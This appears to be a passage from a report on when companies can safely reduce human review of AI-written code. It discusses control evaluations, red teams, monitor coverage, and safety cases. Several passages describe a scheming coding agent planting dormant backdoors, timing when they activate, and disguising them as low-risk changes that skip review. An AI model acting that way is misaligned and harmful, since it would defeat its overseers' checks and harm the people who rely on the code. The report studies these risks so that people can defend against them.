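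Honeycomb, which makes tools for monitoring software, reports in *30 to 70 PRs a Day* that merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74, while the AI-written share of its new code went from almost nothing to more than 80%. Incidents grew roughly in proportion to the number of changes. Honeycomb was measuring the effect of higher output rather than of less review, but its results show why a guardrail based on incidents per change can miss a rise in total incidents. That rate stayed about the same, yet with the same growth in changes, a company that used to have four incidents a month would have about ten.

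Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, tightened its checks after two major outages in late 2025. It started a program called "Code Orange: Fail Small" to make its systems more resilient. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes one part of the program, an AI review system. Up to seven specialized AI reviewers examine each change, and a coordinating agent weighs their findings and can block the merge. The system had handled tens of thousands of pull requests by April 2026.

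An AI reviewer also approves changes in which it finds no problems. It adds a layer of protection if a person must still approve the change afterwards, but replaces one if not. A report that a company "uses AI review" is therefore weak evidence about whether its checks have become stricter.

### Why sabotage hardly affects these figures

A dormant backdoor gives engineers no reason to revert a change or declare an incident, so it barely affects any of these outcomes. Suppose a team merges 10,000 changes in a quarter and reverts 300 of them. Ten of the changes contain backdoors, and the team reverts one of these because of an unrelated bug. The backdoors have therefore added at most one revert. Chance could move the quarterly total by more than 30 in either direction, so even a hundred such backdoors would be hard to detect from reverts alone.

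Longer observation would reveal only backdoors that become active or that somebody discovers by accident. No waiting period can establish that the code is safe, because whoever plants a backdoor can choose when it takes effect. After years of data, a company may have good reason to trust its review process for bugs but barely better evidence about sabotage than it started with.

Good outcomes could make the problem worse. If the revert rate stays low, managers have a reason to let a larger share of changes merge without human review, much as a reviewer may relax after a long run of good code.

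### Comparing defects across levels of oversight

Chan and colleagues propose more informative records, which they call oversight effectiveness retrospectives. A company would take random samples of its AI's work, such as pull requests and analyses of experiments, and record for each item:

- whether people reviewed it, and how
- how much AI systems helped with that review
- what defects it had and how severe they were
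- when somebody found each defect: during review, between review and production, or after production.

The company would then report, for each level of oversight, the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to find. Anthropic's published figures combine changes that nobody approved with changes that two people approved. Separate figures would at least show whether the low-risk tier is as safe as the team expects.

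When each defect was found is especially important. Careful reviewers find more defects, which can make the code they read look worse, so a review process should be judged by the defects it let through.

Simple comparisons between tiers would still be misleading, because companies give the most review to the most dangerous code. Changes that two people approved may well have more serious defects than corrections to documentation that nobody approved. A company could solve this by assigning human review at random within a tier. Suppose it takes 4,000 low-risk changes and has people review half of them:

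| | No human review | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Defects that people found in review | 0 | 40 |
| Defects found later | 30 | 12 |
| All known defects | 30 | 52 |

Human review reduced escaped defects from 30 to 12, or from 1.5% of changes to 0.6%. The bottom row shows 52 known defects in the reviewed group and only 30 in the unreviewed group, even though random assignment means the two groups probably started with about the same number. About 22 defects are therefore probably still undiscovered in the unreviewed changes, although with numbers this small the figure could be from about 4 to 40. Neither the revert rate nor the incident rate would have revealed them.

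The main value of such records would be to measure what human review contributes when the changes are real and the reviewers are busy. A company could also plant backdoors in both groups, count how many more the human reviewers catch, and remove them all before they reach production.

Without planted backdoors, the comparison, like other outcome data, misses problems that nobody detects. Chan and colleagues also warn that later tests and monitoring may be better at catching human errors than AI errors, which would make AI-written code appear to have fewer defects than it does.

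Chan and colleagues call these retrospectives the most demanding of the oversight measures they recommend to companies. They rate the feasibility of keeping the records as low to moderate, partly because many changes mix human and AI work and a company has to track which is which. Comparing companies would also be difficult, since one may count a quick glance as human review and another may count only a detailed audit. Chan and colleagues rate the results as moderately to highly sensitive, because a company that published them could expose weaknesses in its oversight.

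## From a test result to a decision to cut review

The payroll company wants its engineers to stop skimming the 190 pull requests a day that its monitor ranks low. To justify that, it needs an argument that leads from the test result to the decision. Engineers in safety-critical industries call a written argument of this kind a safety case. Researchers have sketched one for AI control, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that nobody has yet demonstrated one. The company's argument would have five premises:

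1. The checks cover nearly everything the AI does.
2. The red team was strong enough.
3. The test tasks and conditions match real work.
4. When the checks catch something, somebody acts on it in time.
5. The remaining risk is acceptable.

### Evidence for each premise

To measure coverage, the company has to compare the activity its checks examined with an independent record of what its agents did. A count based on the monitor's own logs will always look complete, because activity that never reached the monitor is missing from the logs too. In a 2026 exercise, researchers from METR and Redwood Research estimated that 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, CNA reported. In March, OpenAI had said that less than 0.1% of its traffic was unmonitored, according to IT Brief UK. The two figures may not describe the same traffic, but the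 gap between them is a good reason to have outsiders measure coverage.

To support the premise that the red team was strong enough, the company needs the full curve of catch rate against red-team effort, and evidence that the attacking model really tried. The premise usually fails because the red team stopped while more effort was still lowering the catch rate.

Even if the planted changes look realistic, people may behave differently in a test. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 old screening exams, half of which showed cancer. They caught 81% of the cancers and raised false alarms on 33% of the healthy exams, compared with 61% and 2% when the same exams first went through ordinary screening. They were apparently quicker to suspect cancer when it was common. A company can look for the same effect by comparing how often its auditors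 reject honest changes during the test and in an ordinary week. If they reject many more during the test, their catch rate in the test is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work.

The fourth premise concerns what happens after an alert. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an incident within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. At the 30,000 merges a day that Anthropic's main repository reached that month, about 375 changes would merge in those 18 minutes. One quick response also doesn't show how quickly responders usually act. Unannounced drills would be better evidence if testers recorded whether the responders recognized the attack and stopped other copies of the model. Twenty drills without a failure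 would support a failure rate below about 14%.

The company has to correct the measured catch rate for the weaknesses it has found before it can judge the remaining risk. The table uses the eight-week red-team result from the earlier example, on the assumptions that auditors lose as much of their catch rate in ordinary work as the radiologists did and that coverage is 90%.

| Correction | Share of attempts stopped |
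|---|---|
| As first measured | 86% |
| After a stronger red team | 74% |
| With auditors performing as in ordinary work | 56% |
| With 90% coverage | 50% |

Skimming would add to that 50%. If the engineers catch 12% of the backdoors that the other checks miss in the pull requests they skim, the company now stops about 55% of attempts. If they catch 54%, it stops about 72%. Ending the skimming would increase successful attempts by about a tenth in the first case and about three quarters in the second.

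Whether either increase is acceptable depends on the damage one backdoor could do. A payroll company may be able to recover a stolen salary, but the damage from a backdoor in the code an AI company uses to train its next model could be much harder to undo. Someone who would be accountable for the loss should set the limit, rather than the team that would save time.

Doubts about the premises also add up. Suppose the company is 90% sure of each of the four factual premises (coverage, red-team strength, realism and response). If its doubts are independent, it can be only about 66% sure that all four hold. In the worst case, where no two premises would fail together, the figure is 60%. To be 95% sure overall without assuming independence, the company would need to be almost 99% sure of each.

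### Qualifying a tool in aviation

Makers of aircraft software already have rules for replacing human checks with tools. DO-178C, a standard from the US aviation body RTCA, lists the objectives the software must meet, and its companion DO-330 covers the tools used to build and check it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the two documents as one way to comply with US airworthiness rules.

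A company must qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required process if nobody verifies the tool's output (Forum for Aeronautical Software, *Tool Qualification Impacts*, 2020). If people still verify the output, the tool does not need to be qualified. Pothon writes in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (2013) that the committee wanted to encourage automated tools, as long as they were at least as dependable as the manual processes they replaced.

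The required qualification level ranges from 1, the strictest, to 5. It depends on what the tool does and how severe a failure of the aircraft software would be. Level A software is the most critical.

| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the software, so it could insert an error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Checks the software, and its result also justifies dropping or reducing a different check | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
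| Checks the software, with no effect on other checks | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A tool at level 1 must meet 76 objectives, compared with 14 at level 5. None of those 14 requires evidence about how the developer built the tool. At level 4, the developer must also write requirements that describe everything the tool does and verify that the tool meets them. The middle row is stricter for critical software because, as Pothon explains, DO-178C relies on several layers of checking, and the company is using the tool to justify removing one.

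An AI monitor used to justify ending human review would belong in that middle row. A control evaluation tests whether the monitor catches backdoors, but engineers who stop reading code also stop catching design mistakes and ordinary bugs. The coding agent would belong in the top row unless something independent checked its output. Once people stop reading the code, the monitor is the main independent check left, and a monitor that is a copy of the coding model would hardly be independent.

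Two DO-330 requirements would be awkward to apply to AI monitors. Companies have to explain how they ensure that a tool is deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output, according to another paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, but a language model may score the same change differently on two readings. At levels 1 to 4, the tools used to verify a tool also need qualification if nobody checks their output, the Forum adds. By that standard, an AI judge that decides which planted backdoors count as caught would need its own evidence of accuracy.

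The comparison with aviation fails when the source of the errors can adapt. Tool qualification guards against tools that introduce or hide errors by accident. A code checker may fail to recognize one kind of mistake, but the compiler doesn't search for that weakness and exploit it, as a scheming coding agent might. Testing a monitor against a list of requirements therefore shows only that it handles the cases its developers thought of. A monitor should have to pass such tests before it replaces people, but it would also need to be tested by a red team.

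### Cutting human readings in breast screening

The Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI directly tested reducing human checking. The AI scored each woman's scans from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist instead of the usual two, and those that scored 10 still went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

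| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first three rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from Gommers and colleagues. The interval-cancer result met the trial's non-inferiority margin but did not prove that AI reduces these cancers, despite AusDoc's headline about a 12% cut.

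This randomized comparison is much better evidence than any software company has published about cutting review. The researchers also reported a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women before the full results (Sánchez, *Augmentation or erosion?*, 2026). But Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

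But the cut was smaller than the one many software companies are considering. Readings per woman fell from about 2.1 to 1.2, and at least one radiologist still read every scan. The trial is evidence for removing a second reader from most cases, not for removing the only reader, as a company does when it lets low-risk code merge without human approval.

An AI with information about which code changes skip human review could disguise a backdoor as one of them, whereas a cancer can't deliberately lower its risk score to avoid a second radiologist. MASAI's result also stays relevant for years because next year's tumors will resemble this year's, but a company's next coding model may behave quite differently from the one it tested.

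### What existing rules require

The main US guidance on secure software doesn't require people to read code. In *Review and/or Analyze Human-Readable Code to Identify Vulnerabilities*, part of its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), NIST asks an organization to decide whether to use human review, automated tools or both. NIST published a draft of a new version, *SSDF Version 1.2*, for comment in December 2025. NIST's larger catalog of security controls includes one for manual code review, but it applies only to the code the organization specifies, as Cloudaware's *SA-11(4) Developer Testing and Evaluation* shows.

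The payment-card industry's standard, PCI DSS, requires companies to review all their custom software. The review can be manual, automated or a combination, according to WithPCI, a site that reproduces the standard. A stricter requirement applies only if a company does manual reviews before release. According to WithPCI's *If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, someone who knows secure coding and didn't write the change must then review it, and management must approve it. This requirement therefore doesn't apply to a company that replaces its reviewers with a tool.

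Other guidance gives human review a larger role. DISA's *Application Security and Development Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2025), written for US defense systems, calls it best practice to combine automated tools with manual review. The *Security code review* page of P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software supply chain risks, calls manual review by another programmer "essential for finding vulnerabilities injected with malicious intent" and treats automated tools as a supplement. The experiments with planted flaws suggest that this overestimates hurried reviewers.

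None of these requirements sets a minimum catch rate for people or tools. A company could remove human review, still comply with the NIST and payment-card rules, and not know how many backdoors its checks would miss.

### Cutting review in stages

A company can limit the damage from a mistaken decision by cutting review gradually, starting with the code where a backdoor would do the least harm. P-SSCRM's *Security code review policy* similarly bases the choice between human and automated review on the software's criticality and stage of development.

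Suppose that of the payroll company's 190 low-ranked changes a day, 60 affect documentation and internal reports, 90 affect ordinary product code, and 40 affect payments, access rights or the build system. Skimming each change takes ten minutes.

| Stage | Changes skimmed per day | Engineers' time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 190 | 32 hours |
| 1. Stop skimming documentation and internal reports | 130 | 22 hours |
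| 2. Skim only a random half of ordinary product changes | 85 | 14 hours |
| 3. Stop skimming ordinary product changes | 40 | 7 hours |

The company should sort changes by their value to an attacker. Instruction files for coding agents, for example, look like documentation but belong with the 40 sensitive changes. Skimming those 40 takes only seven hours a day, so the company could reasonably keep doing it even if the monitor performs well on them.

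Because stage 2 selects half of the changes at random, the company can compare similar changes with and without human review before it stops reading them. The company should move to the next stage only after the checks have caught enough backdoors planted in the code that the next stage would exempt from human review. Several months without incidents would be a poor substitute for this test, because dormant backdoors don't cause incidents.

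### When a result expires

Aviation regulators don't treat a qualified tool as qualified forever. If the tool or its operating environment changes, the FAA expects an analysis of the effects. For a checking tool qualified under the older edition of the rules, the company must then verify the tool again or requalify it. A control evaluation depends on more moving parts, so more events should void its result:

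| Event | Why the old result no longer holds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New coding model | It may find better attacks | Run a new red-team exercise with that model |
| New monitor, instructions or threshold | It may miss different backdoors | Rerun saved backdoors, then plant new ones |
| New language or kind of task | The test never covered it | Plant backdoors in that kind of work |
| New way for agents to run code | Coverage may have fallen | Count coverage again |
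| More changes or fewer auditors | People read a smaller share | Recalculate the catch rate for the new audit budget |
| Discovery of a better attack policy | The worst-case catch rate is lower | Measure the catch rate against that policy |
| Discovery of a real backdoor that the checks missed | The threat is no longer hypothetical | Restore review and search earlier changes |

Rerunning saved backdoors takes little effort and quickly shows whether a new monitor is worse than the old one at catching them. It is weak evidence about a new coding model, whose attacks may look nothing like the saved ones. The result should also have an expiry date, because the mix of work can change gradually, with no single event to prompt a new test.

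Frequent model upgrades could make testing take more time than reduced review saves. At stage 3, the payroll company saves about 25 hours a day, or 125 hours a week. Suppose two testers need four weeks, or 320 hours in total, to test each new coding model, and the company returns to full review while they work. If a new model arrives every 12 weeks, the company gets eight weeks of reduced review and saves 1,000 hours. If one arrives every six weeks, it gets only two weeks of reduced review and saves 250 hours, fewer than the testers spent. The company could test each model before deploying it, but then its engineers would have to wait four weeks for every upgrade.

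### Restoring human review

It is safer to have review return automatically when a test result expires, and to require a decision to reduce it again. Otherwise, somebody has to choose to slow down their colleagues' work in order to restore review. Between tests, someone whose performance isn't judged by how much code the company ships, such as the head of security, should be able to restore review immediately. The engineering managers who want less review shouldn't be able to overrule that person.

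Bodkin and colleagues propose similar rules for a different kind of audit. When a team fails the audit, the company pauses the release of every system that depends on the audited work. The hold stays in place during an appeal and ends only when the auditors verify the fix. Engineering and research leaders enforce the hold, and the auditors check that they do. After repeated failures, the team loses its authority to release anything, and the company rolls back the affected releases.

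The company also needs enough reviewers to follow its rule. If it had reassigned the engineers who used to skim at stage 3, it would still have time for ten close readings and 40 skims a day. Restoring full review would then mean merging 50 changes a day instead of 200 until others could help. Managers who haven't planned for that will be tempted to ignore the rule.

Reviewers may also lose skill. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who began using AI during colonoscopies. When they later worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before they began using AI. The study compared only the periods before and after, so something else may have caused the fall. Even so, a company could guard against skill loss by restoring full review for a randomly chosen week each quarter. Planting backdoors during that week would show whether its engineers could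 still catch them.

### Whether detection can replace understanding

Bodkin and colleagues object that catching bad code doesn't ensure that anyone understands the good code. They argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, and that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone proves the review adequate. The checks are also software, so people who don't understand them can't tell whether they work. Chan and colleagues similarly define oversight as both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, but a catch rate measures only part of the control.

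Some experimental evidence supports this worry. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. The effect could be smaller for engineers who already know their codebase.

As a remedy, Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, which resembles the oral defense of a thesis. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a new component, and study it in advance. They then call the people responsible to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, at short notice. Those people must explain the design, how the code behaves, how it can fail and why they made the main choices, without using AI to produce the answers. Every important aspect needs at least one person who can explain it. They don't have to explain a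 neural network's behavior beyond what the field generally understands.

A modest number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If 25% of the work would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 10% would fail, 22 audits give a 90% chance. But if only 1% would fail, 22 audits give just a 20% chance.

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 52 hours per audit, plus the work of giving the auditors access and training. Over the pilot's three months, stage 3 would save the payroll company about 1,500 hours, so the audits would use up roughly three quarters of the savings. A smaller company might manage with fewer audits.

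No company has yet tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if a pilot found no gaps in understanding, this could mean either that staff understood their work or that the audits were bad at finding gaps. The audits could also miss secret projects.

The audit's main weakness against sabotage is that people can understand everything they asked for and still not know about a backdoor. The engineer responsible for the overtime fix could explain the rounding rule perfectly and pass the audit, even though the code also redirected a colleague's salary. An auditor might notice the extra lines while preparing, but would then be acting as another code reviewer who sees very few changes.

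Understanding code is more useful when something unexpected happens. Andres Freund found the xz backdoor partly because he knew how long a login should take. Engineers who know the payment code well can also better judge whether an alert is real, and a company would need them if it had to restore review. It could use comprehension audits to check whether it still has such engineers.
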